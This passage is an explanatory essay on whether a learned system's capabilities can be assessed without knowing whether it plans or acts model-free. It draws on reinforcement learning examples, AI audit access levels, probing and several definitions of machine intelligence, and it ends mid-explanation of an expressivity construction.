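# Can a learned system's capabilities be judged without knowing whether it plans or acts model-free?

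## What is the difference between planning by simulation and acting model-free?

A learned system that plans by simulation predicts the result of each available action and takes the one with the best predicted result. A model-free system chooses an action directly from the current situation, without predicting what will follow.

On one view, a system's capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions as opposed to what it did on one test, depends on the information that went into it, and how it turns that information into action is an engineering detail. On the opposite view, two systems with the same test scores may behave differently once conditions change, and knowing whether each one plans or acts model-free helps predict when. The evidence comes from laboratory animals, language models and game-playing programs, but most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning,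 the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores for its behaviour.

### Policies, values and models

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent. It observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to enough reward later.

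*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1.

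A *policy* is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does, whether or not the system plans. A lookup table with one action per state is a policy, and so is a chess program that examines a million positions before each move.

A *value function* estimates the total discounted reward an agent can expect from some point onwards. The most relevant version here, Q(s,a), gives the value of taking action a in state s and then following some policy. These values satisfy a recursive rule called the Bellman equation, which says that an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the agent's next action, averaged over the states the agent might reach.

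A *world model* is information that can be used to predict the results of actions, whether designers built it in or the system learned it in training. Moerland and colleagues offer a practical test for whether a model is explicit: it can be queried in any order. A program with a chess board in memory can try a move, take it back and try another, whereas a kitchen robot that drops a glass can't undo the drop. The rules of chess supply an exact model, but engineers usually have to fit the robot's model to data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to adjust the model's parameters to minimize the difference between the next states it predicts and the ones that actually followed.

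*Planning* means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences when deciding. *Search* is planning that examines many possible sequences of actions, such as a tree of chess moves and replies. A *reactive policy* maps situations to actions without evaluating future consequences when it acts. *Model-free training* adjusts a policy or value estimates from reward, without a component dedicated to predicting the environment. People often call reactive policies "model-free" as well, which causes much confusion.

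### One choice, two ways to make it

Suppose an agent stands at a junction, S. Going left leads to room A, which is worth 10, and going right leads to room B, which is worth 4. The episode ends when the agent enters either room.

A planner stores four facts: left from S leads to A, right from S leads to B, A gives a reward of 10, and B gives a reward of 4. At S, it predicts that left would lead to A and looks up the 10, then predicts that right would lead to B and looks up the 4. It compares the two rewards and goes left. It has no stored entry for "go left at S", so it works out that choice when it reaches S.

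A model-free learner stores two numbers, Q(S,left) = 10 and Q(S,right) = 4. At S it takes the action with the larger number, so it also goes left. It has no record that left leads to A, or that the 10 comes from A.

In Q-learning, a standard model-free method, those two numbers come from practice. After every real step the agent applies an update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

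Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The "max" takes the largest stored value among the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor defined above. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves, and the arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old entry. The bracket is the error in the old entry's prediction, measured against the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

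Suppose both entries start at zero and α is 0.5. Nothing follows room A, so the max term is zero and the first trip left changes Q(S,left) to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. The second trip brings it to 7.5, the third to 8.75 and the tenth to about 9.99. Trips right bring Q(S,right) to 2, then 3, then 3.5, approaching 4. The agent has to try going right now and then. If it goes left first and always takes the larger entry afterwards, it will never learn the reward in room B.

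The γ term matters when rewards are further away. Suppose a doorway, D, is one step before S and has a single action, "forward", which gives no reward. An agent that steps forward from D lands in S, where the largest stored value is 10, so with γ = 0.9 the update moves Q(D,forward) towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Over many steps, values spread back from rewarded places to the places that lead to them. A model-free learner can learn to act well on distant rewards this way, because each entry already includes an estimate of later rewards.

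An agent that compares predictions of future reward, such as Q(S,left), is evaluating consequences as a planner does, but only in a loose sense. It predicts no states and considers no actions beyond the immediate choice. It looks up a total learned in training, which it cannot break down into "A comes next" and "A gives a reward of 10". *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which an agent plans only if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The Q-learner at S forms no plans. Some model-free learners store even less, since methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly can learn to go left at S without learning any values.

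An observer cannot tell the two agents apart, because both turn left at S every time and will keep doing so as long as the rooms and their rewards do not change.

Planning takes more computation at the moment of choice, while acting model-free relies more on earlier training. Take a maze where every route passes through ten junctions with two options at each, and every sequence of turns leads somewhere different. A planner that checks every route has 2^10, or 1,024, of them to evaluate before its first step. A Q-learner with a table only compares two numbers at each junction, but it first needs good entries for all 1,023 junctions in the maze, which it learns by walking through it. Researchers call the Q-learner's kind of answer *amortised* because training computes it in advance and stores it. Conjecture's AI safety post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts this with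 "direct" optimisation, which works out an answer for each case as it arises. The post argues that with unlimited computing power, the direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortised one would find only the best estimate that its training data support. That seems right as long as the direct optimiser has an accurate model, since more computing power doesn't correct errors in the model.

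### Systems in between

Few working systems fit one category as cleanly as the two agents at S, and researchers do not agree on where planning begins. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) uses the term for any algorithm that spends extra computation to improve predictions or behaviour without consuming new data. That definition can include experience replay, a common technique in which the agent keeps a record of past steps and runs the update rule on them again. Replaying "left from S, arrived in A, received 10" changes Q(S,left) exactly as a query to an accurate model would, and according to the paper, replay and a model may be indistinguishable for steps the agent has already taken. If planning has to happen at the moment of decision, though, replay does not qualify, because it changes the stored numbers but not how the agent uses them to choose.

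Model-based methods differ in when they plan. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent uses a model to select its next action, from background planning, in which it uses a model to keep improving a stored value estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* similarly divides model-based methods into those that learn a model and plan with it and those that learn a model to speed up model-free training.

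Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990, is the classic case of background planning. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its Q values and records what happened in a model. It then draws simulated steps from the model and applies the same update to them. At the junction, one real trip into each room and nine simulated repeats of each would bring the Q values to about 9.99 and 4, whereas the plain Q-learner needs ten real trips into each room. When it acts, the Dyna agent reads its table just as the Q-learner does and runs no simulation, although the model helped produce the values in the table.

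AlphaZero mixes stored and computed answers in a different way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this DeepMind program, which learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the game's expected result. Before moving, the program simulates a series of games from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have not often tried. The search then produces new move probabilities, π, based on how often the simulations took each move, and the program uses these to choose its move.

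Training makes the network imitate the search. Once a game has ended with result z, the program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the following quantity:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The middle term is smallest when p matches π, so it pulls the network's immediate move preferences towards those the search reached after its simulations. The last term keeps the weights small, and c sets how strongly it does so. Search therefore improves the network, and the improved network guides the next search, so the network gradually learns to do without simulation more of what once required it. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the older kind, AlphaZero did not lose a game, although it examined 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which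 concentrates the search on the most promising lines. It would therefore be misleading to credit AlphaZero's strength to planning or stored knowledge alone.

Moerland and colleagues propose two tests for classifying such cases. The first is whether the algorithm uses a model. The second is whether it keeps a "global" solution, which is stored permanently and covers all states, or only a "local" one, which covers some states and is then discarded. Pure planning uses a model and a local solution, while model-free reinforcement learning uses a global solution and no model. AlphaZero has both a model and a global solution, and they class it as model-based reinforcement learning, though they concede that the boundaries between the fields have generally stayed vague. Their scheme sorts algorithms well enough, but it classifies them by how they are designed, and a trained neural network may do things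 that its design does not specify.

### Training, architecture and computation

The label "model-free" can describe a training method, an architecture, or a computation. A training method is model-free if it uses reward to adjust a policy or value estimates and doesn't train any component to predict the environment. An architecture is model-free if it has no built-in simulator. A computation is model-free if the trained system goes from situation to action without evaluating consequences. The junction is a clean example because its two-entry table is model-free in all three senses, but a larger system can be model-free in one sense and not in another.

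| System | Model in training | Simulator in the design for acting | What happens at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | None | None | The agent reads stored values and takes the largest |
| Dyna with a table | Learned from experience | None | The agent reads stored values and takes the largest |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Yes | Tree search, with a network as guide |
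| AlphaZero's network without the search | The rules of the game | None | One pass through the network; the design does not settle what goes on inside |
| Recurrent network with model-free training | None | None | Repeated passes; the design does not settle what goes on inside |

Dyna shows that a system can use a model in training without planning when it acts. The bottom row of the table concerns the converse, whether a system trained without a model can still plan when it acts, and this is harder to settle. Training rewards a network for good actions, however it arrives at them. If predicting consequences is a good way to find those actions, and the network has enough internal steps to do it, then training could in principle produce a planner that nobody designed. Conjecture's post raises this possibility but also gives a reason to doubt it: tree search needs iteration and branching, and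 a network with a fixed number of steps per decision and no internal loop has little room for either.

That doubt applies less to recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves. Bush and colleagues studied an agent with three recurrent layers that runs three rounds of computation for every action. It learned model-free from 250 million steps of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its architecture has no simulator, yet the researchers report that it plans. Language models have a different kind of loop, in which each word they write becomes input for the next. Someone who has read the training code for any of these systems knows how it learned but still has to find out what it computes.

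### Judging a system from outside and from inside

*Black-box assessment* judges a system only from its inputs and outputs. *White-box assessment* adds access to the system's weights or to its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two further kinds of access. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each output. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the system itself, including its source code, its training data and the developer's test results.

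Development documents describe a system's training method and architecture, queries show its behaviour, and examining its internals gives the most direct evidence about its computation. At the junction, a tester who can only ask "what do you do at S?" gets the answer "left" from both agents, but a tester who can inspect their memories finds four facts in one and two numbers in the other.

Black-box testing still has merits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The paper counts it as an advantage that such tests don't depend on a system's inner workings, so the same test applies to any system. It also says that testers can query an AI system repeatedly, and that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.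 That guarantee is strongest for inputs similar to those tested. Casper and colleagues object that an AI system has too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant and can miss failures that typical test sets do not contain. A single query is enough for the junction, which has only one situation, but no tester could try every chess position.

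Inspecting a neural network is also harder than inspecting a table, because its weights carry no labels. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read particular information from a network's activations. A linear probe holds one list of weights for each possible answer, multiplies the activations by each list, adds up the products and returns the answer with the highest total. Bush and colleagues used probes that read 32 activations for one square of the Sokoban board and chose among five answers. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little room to memorise its training examples. They also trained baseline probes on the raw picture of the board. If a baseline does just as well, the information can be read directly from the input, and the probe's success is little evidence of what the network has worked out.

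Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that the information is present. Suppose a network at the junction can see a map on the wall. Its activations may carry "left leads to A" simply because the map is in view, and a probe may read this perfectly, even though the network turns left out of a stored preference and would do so without the map. To test whether the information affects behaviour, researchers make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations, and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. In this case, they would overwrite the activations to carry "left leads to B, right leads to A". A network that uses the map information should then turn right to reach A. If it still turns left, it probably wasn't using the information, or the intervention missed where the network stores it.

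If overwriting what a probe has found changes a network's behaviour, that does not by itself show that the network plans. Any network, planner or not, has to encode its chosen action somewhere before it acts. The probe may have found only that encoding, such as "about to turn left", and overwriting it would redirect a purely reactive policy as well. Bush and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that their agent was evaluating its plans, such as dropping a promising route that turns out to be blocked and forming a longer one.

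## Why might information in and capability out be all that matters?

On the black-box view, only information in and capability out matter, so an assessor can skip inspecting a network's activations, which takes far more work than asking it questions.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend a position close to the view that only information in and capability out matter. They define machine intelligence mathematically and call their approach "unabashedly functional", because in practice they care about "how well something works". Their best argument for ignoring a system's insides is a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a room that gives fitting answers in Chinese although nobody inside understands the language. They answer that if understanding affects measurable performance anywhere, a broad enough test will already measure that effect, and if it doesn't,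 it has no practical importance. The same argument can be made about planning.

Set out in steps, the case for the black-box view is:

1. Two systems with the same input-output mapping score the same on every possible test.
2. A system affects the world only through its outputs.
3. The information a system received, through its design, its training and its current input, limits what it can do.
4. So once an assessor knows that information and the mapping, the mechanism adds nothing.

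The main problem with the argument is that its conclusion assumes the assessor knows the whole mapping. Its premises also need some care.

### Same mapping, same score

Systems with the same mapping score the same almost by definition, but sharing a mapping is a demanding condition. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a function, π, that takes the entire history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. They don't specify how it arrives at those probabilities, and even allow the agent to be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. Two agents share a mapping only if they give the same probabilities after every possible history. If the planner and the Q-learner at the junction would respond differently to a change in room A, they have different mappings, however long they have behaved alike.

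The mapping should also include timing. A search program and a stored table may choose the same chess move, but if the search takes an hour, the program will lose a five-minute game.

Legg and Hutter turn the idea into a single score, which they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π), summed over all environments μ in E

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024. This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial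 Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Other weights would rank agents differently, but an agent's score still wouldn't depend on how it chooses its actions.

The score is higher for systems that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one complicated environment and badly everywhere else, so it ranks below a simple learner that records which rewards tend to follow each action and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter also describe a learner that looks two rewards ahead, and they test it on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward immediately. Climbing brings no reward, but sliding down on the next turn brings more than five times as much as resting for both turns. The simple learner mostly rests, while the forward-looking one climbs and so gets a higher score.

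The climbing is due to the reward, though, not to looking ahead. A Q-learner that could tell the top of the slide from the bottom would also learn to climb, because its estimated value for climbing would come to include the value of sliding down. The same holds for AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent that weighs every possible future before each action and gets the highest possible score. A table listing AIXI's action for every history would get the same score without weighing any futures.

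Nardo, in *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, gives a more philosophical reason for not caring about the difference. Nardo objects to remarks such as "it isn't planning, it's just predicting words", and proposes that if two tasks reduce to one another, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really doing". Task X reduces to task Y if, given any machine that does Y, one could build another machine that uses it to do X with little extra work. A phone only shows coloured pixels, but anyone who wants the shortest route to the pub can get it from those pixels with little effort. According to Nardo, that is all people mean when they say that the phone finds the route.

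Nardo lists planning actions among the impressive things that people deny machines are doing, and searching a tree and querying a lookup table among the humble things they say machines do instead. The criterion settles less about planning than these lists suggest, because it compares tasks, which Nardo defines by how they transform information or change the world. Choosing a good chess move is such a task. Forming possible lines of play and evaluating them is one way to do it, so two machines can do the same task while only one of them plans.

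A commenter on Nardo's post adds that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. When the reduction is only partial, the two descriptions of a machine can lead to different predictions in unfamiliar situations, and one of them will be wrong. The discussion gives the example of Godot, a game engine that uses shortcuts to reproduce the usual look of a lit scene. Someone who thinks of it as a simulator of light will predict its pictures well enough until a scene contains many odd reflective and translucent materials.

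### Effects that bypass the outputs

A finished system in ordinary use can fairly be said to have all its effects through its outputs, as long as "outputs" includes the time and energy it uses. The claim is less secure when people are going to alter the system, because two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights, and the same further training may then change them in different ways. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat a model that has had further training as a new model. On that view the claim still holds for each model, but a developer cannot tell what the new model will be like from how the old one maps inputs to outputs.

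Some questions about a system, such as whether it feels pain, are also not about its effects. A commenter on Nardo's post points out that one can easily write a program that prints a scream and a plea for the pain to stop whenever somebody presses a button. This output isn't good evidence of pain, though the same words from a person would be. A defender of the black-box view can accept this and reply that the view is about capability, not feeling.

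### Information as a limit

Suppose someone hides a prize behind one of ten doors at random. An agent with no information about the prize's location has a one in ten chance of finding it on the first try, however much it plans. In this sense, information limits capability.

The information a system receives limits its capability but does not determine it. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. AlphaZero started from those rules and became one of the strongest players in the world, while a program that picks legal moves at random has the same rules and still plays very badly. The difference comes from computation during training and play. An assessor therefore has to measure both the information a system receives and the capability that results.

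Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, combines information in and capability out in one measure. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, a program could store a table of situations with suitable actions and respond to each new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would still generalise as poorly as it did at the start.

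A real example in the same work is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet's alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

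skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much the assessor values each one. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might receive. Its other quantities are:

- *Priors* are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before training.
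- *Experience* is the relevant and new information that it receives in training, on the same scale.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is still missing when one starts from the system as built and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if nothing is missing.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both begin with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 0.9, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The first system therefore counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

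This fraction expresses "information in and capability out", and it has no term for mechanism. Chollet even describes a system's built-in ways of learning as part of "the black box that we seek to characterize". The measure also rates the learning process rather than what that process produces. When engineers train a network to play a game, the training algorithm is the "intelligent system", and the finished network is a "skill program" with a level of skill. Whether the finished network plans is a question about the skill program, and the answer does not enter the formula.

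Black-box access isn't enough to use the measure, though, because the denominator depends on the system's training data and design. The measure also ignores running time. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, but it would never finish choosing its first move. A system that starts with the rules of chess already holds most of this shortest perfect solution, so its priors are close to 1. Legg and Hutter face the same difficulty and suggest that a practical version of their test could use a complexity measure that also counts running time, but running time depends on how a system gets its answers.

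Chollet designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC (now known as ARC-AGI), to put these ideas into practice. A solver must work out the rule behind a puzzle made of grids and apply it to new grids. Chollet argues that a fair test of this kind should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. It should also assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with: that the world contains objects and agents with goals, how small numbers work, and some basic geometry. Unfamiliar tasks make it harder to raise a score just by adding training data, and the short list of assumed knowledge keeps priors comparable. Even so, a score on ARC partly reflects how testers present the puzzles. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 experiment by Mirchandani and colleagues in which language models did significantly better when the text of the puzzles was split differently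 into the units that the models read.

A dialogue called *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it. Kralisch, in *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, argues that Legg and Hutter have defined competence rather than intelligence. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments, so its score on their measure falls, but it would be odd to say that it has become less intelligent.

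Kralisch divides cognition into three levels. At the lowest level, a lookup table connects observations directly to actions. At the second, a model or other algorithm works out the action, and at the third, a process creates and improves those models. Kralisch calls only this third process "intelligence" and notes that it makes no difference to competence in a familiar, unchanging environment. An assessor therefore has to put the agent into new circumstances to measure it.

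Testing a system in new circumstances may not settle the question either. A commenter on the post imagines a hunter-gatherer who can't climb a thorny tree and works out how to knock the fruit down with a long branch. The commenter takes this as an example of the highest level. Kralisch replies that the person may have learned nothing new and just combined existing causal models in a new way. On that reading, success at a new problem is evidence of a flexible model but doesn't show whether the agent can build new ones.

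### From every possible test to the tests actually run

If an assessor knew a system's complete mapping from inputs to outputs, knowing its mechanism would tell them nothing more about its capability. But nobody knows the complete mapping of any system worth assessing. For example, a very small system that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has 2^10, or 1,024, possible input combinations. An assessor who tests 1,000 of them has covered almost 98%, but the system could return either answer for each of the remaining 24. That leaves 2^24, or nearly 17 million, mappings that fit every test result.

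The assessor has to assume something to predict the untested cases. Legg and Hutter show why with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, because the k-th number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. Only a preference for simple rules favours 10. Someone who could read the program that prints the numbers would not need that preference.

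Simplicity can also mislead. Chollet gives a program two training examples, the number −0.75 labelled "false" and the number 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if the number is above zero" is short and fits both. A nearest-neighbour program, which stores the examples and copies the label of the closest one, fits them equally well. The next case is −0.1, and its correct label is "true". The short rule gets this wrong, but the nearest-neighbour program gets it right because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Both programs had perfect scores on the training examples, so only someone who knew how they worked could have predicted that they would disagree at −0.1. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps with prediction, but it doesn't make the more sophisticated mechanism the safer choice, since the program that works more like a lookup table did better here.

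Legg and Hutter accept that any real test could only estimate universal intelligence from a finite sample of environments. They compare this to testing whether a sequence of digits is random. A sequence may pass every statistical test and still have a deeper pattern, and someone who knows the tests in advance can construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. They think this calls for better tests rather than a different definition. This defends the definition well, but it doesn't help an assessor, who has only the tests to rely on.

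Harding and Sharadin address this gap by asking what it takes for a model to have a capability. They think machine learning researchers generally assume that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the question. They object that a model may succeed by coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the ones in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Either way, his score is excellent, but he can't detect forgeries in general.

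Language models do the same thing. Harding and Sharadin describe work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude rules of thumb explained most of its success. One was to say yes whenever the sentences had enough words in common. BERT did worse on examples designed to make those rules fail.

They therefore add the condition that the model is "trying" to do X, meaning that its output is best explained as being directed at X. A model can do X if, in some conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions whenever it is trying. "Trying" is shorthand and doesn't commit them to the model having intentions. To check for it, testers change the input and see whether the output changes when the alteration is relevant to X and stays the same when it is irrelevant. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?",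 its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "plus" replaces the "+" sign. A model that answers 57 only because the user has told it to answer 57 to everything will fail this test, because it will still answer 57 when the numbers change.

This test needs only inputs and outputs, and it improves black-box assessment by giving testers a principled way to choose new questions. It also helps them interpret failures, since a model that fails under one wording may succeed under another, and some abilities may not show in its outputs at all. But Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test cannot separate two explanations that predict the same behaviour under all conditions, and that for some capabilities testers can't find an irrelevant change to make. Behaviour always leaves some doubt about which explanation is best, and they say that resolving it may require looking inside the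 model and intervening on its representations.

They also describe a situation in which none of this matters. If an auctioneer employs Kevin and shows him only vases he has memorised, Kevin can do the job. Memory works as well as skill for a system that will meet only the cases on which it was tested.

### Block's lookup table

Legg and Hutter summarise a 1981 argument by the philosopher Ned Block about an extreme case of memorisation. Block described a machine that consists only of an enormous table of questions and answers but passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The machine seems to have no real intelligence, yet no test of its behaviour could reveal this.

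If a machine operates successfully in a huge range of environments, Legg and Hutter do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers". Their position is consistent, and it seems correct as a claim about capability. Somebody playing chess against a complete table of perfect moves would lose just as surely as against a perfect planner.

A table with a move for every position in one layout of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Bush and colleagues used, can fit easily on a phone. So for a single layout, it is wrong to reply that the table could never exist because it would be too big. Take a layout with 64 open squares and four boxes. There are 635,376 ways to place the boxes, and for each of them the player can stand on any of the 60 remaining squares. That makes 635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560 positions. At one byte per position, the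 table would take up about 38 megabytes.

The point gets stronger as the range of situations grows. The four target squares can also be arranged in 635,376 ways, which brings the total to about 24 trillion entries. If each of the 64 squares can be open or a wall, there are 2^64 wall patterns, or about 18 billion billion, although many would not make a usable puzzle. In conversation, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

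Training sets a tighter limit than storage does. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned from 250 million steps. It could in principle have visited every position of one layout with fixed targets, but 24 trillion positions are nearly 97,000 times the number of steps it had. A network that solves layouts it has never seen can't be retrieving answers stored during training, so it must contain something more compact that applies to many positions.

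This reply's defence of black-box assessment depends on a claim about what is inside the box. On this view, the system can't be a lookup table because its memory and training are limited, so it must have some internal structure that generalises. Those limits are facts about how the system was built. Anyone who trusts a test score for this reason already thinks that mechanism matters, at least to the extent that one kind would make the score worthless.

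The reply also excludes only a table that covers every situation, and a table that covers just the test can be far smaller. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answers have leaked into the training data, 1,000 entries are enough for a perfect score. Legg and Hutter are committed defenders of judging by performance, but they similarly reject IQ tests for machines because of what might be producing the answers. Giving such a test assumes that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose procedures for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human or an ape, but a computer program could be just such a collection and get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else.

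Even when size rules out a table, it does not show that the system plans. The rule "never push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target" covers an enormous number of Sokoban positions in one line, and a reactive policy can follow it without considering any future move. A compact model of how boxes move and a procedure for trying out pushes would also cover them.

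## What can a planner do that a reactive policy cannot?

With unlimited memory and training, a planner can do nothing that a reactive policy cannot, because a table could store every choice the planner would make. Planning can help real systems because their memory, experience and time are limited. A planner can use new information about a distant reward without further practice. It may also need less memory or fewer examples, and it can spend longer on harder cases. All of these advantages have exceptions, and some disappear when a reactive policy gets better inputs or more training.

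### When a reward or a route changes

Suppose each room at the junction now has a single action, "collect", which gives the room's reward, and γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. The Q-learner then stores Q(A,collect) = 10 and Q(B,collect) = 4 as well as Q(S,left) = 10 and Q(S,right) = 4. An experimenter cuts the reward in A from 10 to 1, then starts both agents in A instead of S until they have learned the new amount.

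Back at S, the planner predicts that left leads to A and a reward of 1, and that right leads to B and a reward of 4. It goes right. The Q-learner's entry for A has fallen to 1, but Q(S,left) is still 10, because the update rule changes an entry only when the agent takes that action in that state. So it goes left. With α = 0.5, its next two trips change the entry as follows:

- First trip: 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 1 − 10) = 5.5
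- Second trip: 5.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 1 − 5.5) = 3.25

Since 3.25 is less than 4, the Q-learner goes right on the third trip. Over the first two trips, the planner has collected 8 and the Q-learner only 2.

This is a *revaluation test*, which psychologists also use on animals and people. An agent can pass it without planning at the moment of choice. A Dyna agent that has recorded "left from S leads to A" could run that step through the update rule twice while it waits, which would bring Q(S,left) down to 3.25 before it returned to S. A reactive policy can also pass if it can see the rewards. If a sign at S showed what each room is worth, model-free training with many different pairs of numbers would teach a network to choose the room with the larger number, and it would switch as soon as the sign changed. The planner relies on its model being up to date, so it would have gone left too if nobody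 had shown it the new reward in A.

Peter Dayan proposed a design between the two in 1993, the *successor representation*. For each action, the agent stores how many visits it expects to make to each place afterwards, discounting later visits by γ. It stores the reward at each place separately. To value an action, it multiplies the expected visits by the rewards and adds up the results:

Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) · R(s′), summed over all places s′

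Here M is the expected number of visits and R is the reward. At the junction, going left means one visit to A and none to B, so its value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. When R(A) drops to 1, the value of going left falls to 1 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 1. The agent immediately switches to the right, as the planner does, but without simulating anything, because it only multiplies and adds stored numbers.

A changed route is harder for the successor agent. Suppose the left door opens into a hallway that leads to A, and the right door into one that leads to B, with the rewards back at 10 in A and 4 in B. A builder then swaps the far ends of the hallways, so that the left one leads to B and the right one to A. Both agents learn about this by starting in each hallway a few times, again without going through S. The planner puts the steps together (right door, right-hand hallway, room A) and goes right. The successor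 agent has corrected its expected visits from each hallway, but its entry for "left at S" still predicts a visit to A, so it goes left and receives 4.

More practice may not be enough to fix this. With α = 0.5, each trip left shifts half of the remaining expected visits for "left" from A to B, so the value of going left falls from 10 to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75. It approaches 4 but always stays above it, while the outdated value of going right is exactly 4. An agent that always chooses the higher value would keep going left, so it would have to try the right-hand door at random to discover that it now leads to the better room.

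The stored visits also assume that the agent will keep making the same choices. If a large reward appears in a side room that the agent has always walked past, its expected number of visits there is still zero, so the reward adds nothing to the value of any route. The successor representation handles new rewards well only while the agent's old choices further along the route are still good.

### Simple rules, complicated policies

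The rules of an environment can be much simpler than the best way to act in it. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) construct an environment in which this difference in complexity grows exponentially. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, written here in binary, so 0.1 means a half and 0.01 a quarter. Action 0 deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left. Action 1 does the same, then adds a 1 in the H-th place and incurs a small penalty. H equals 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the point is 1.

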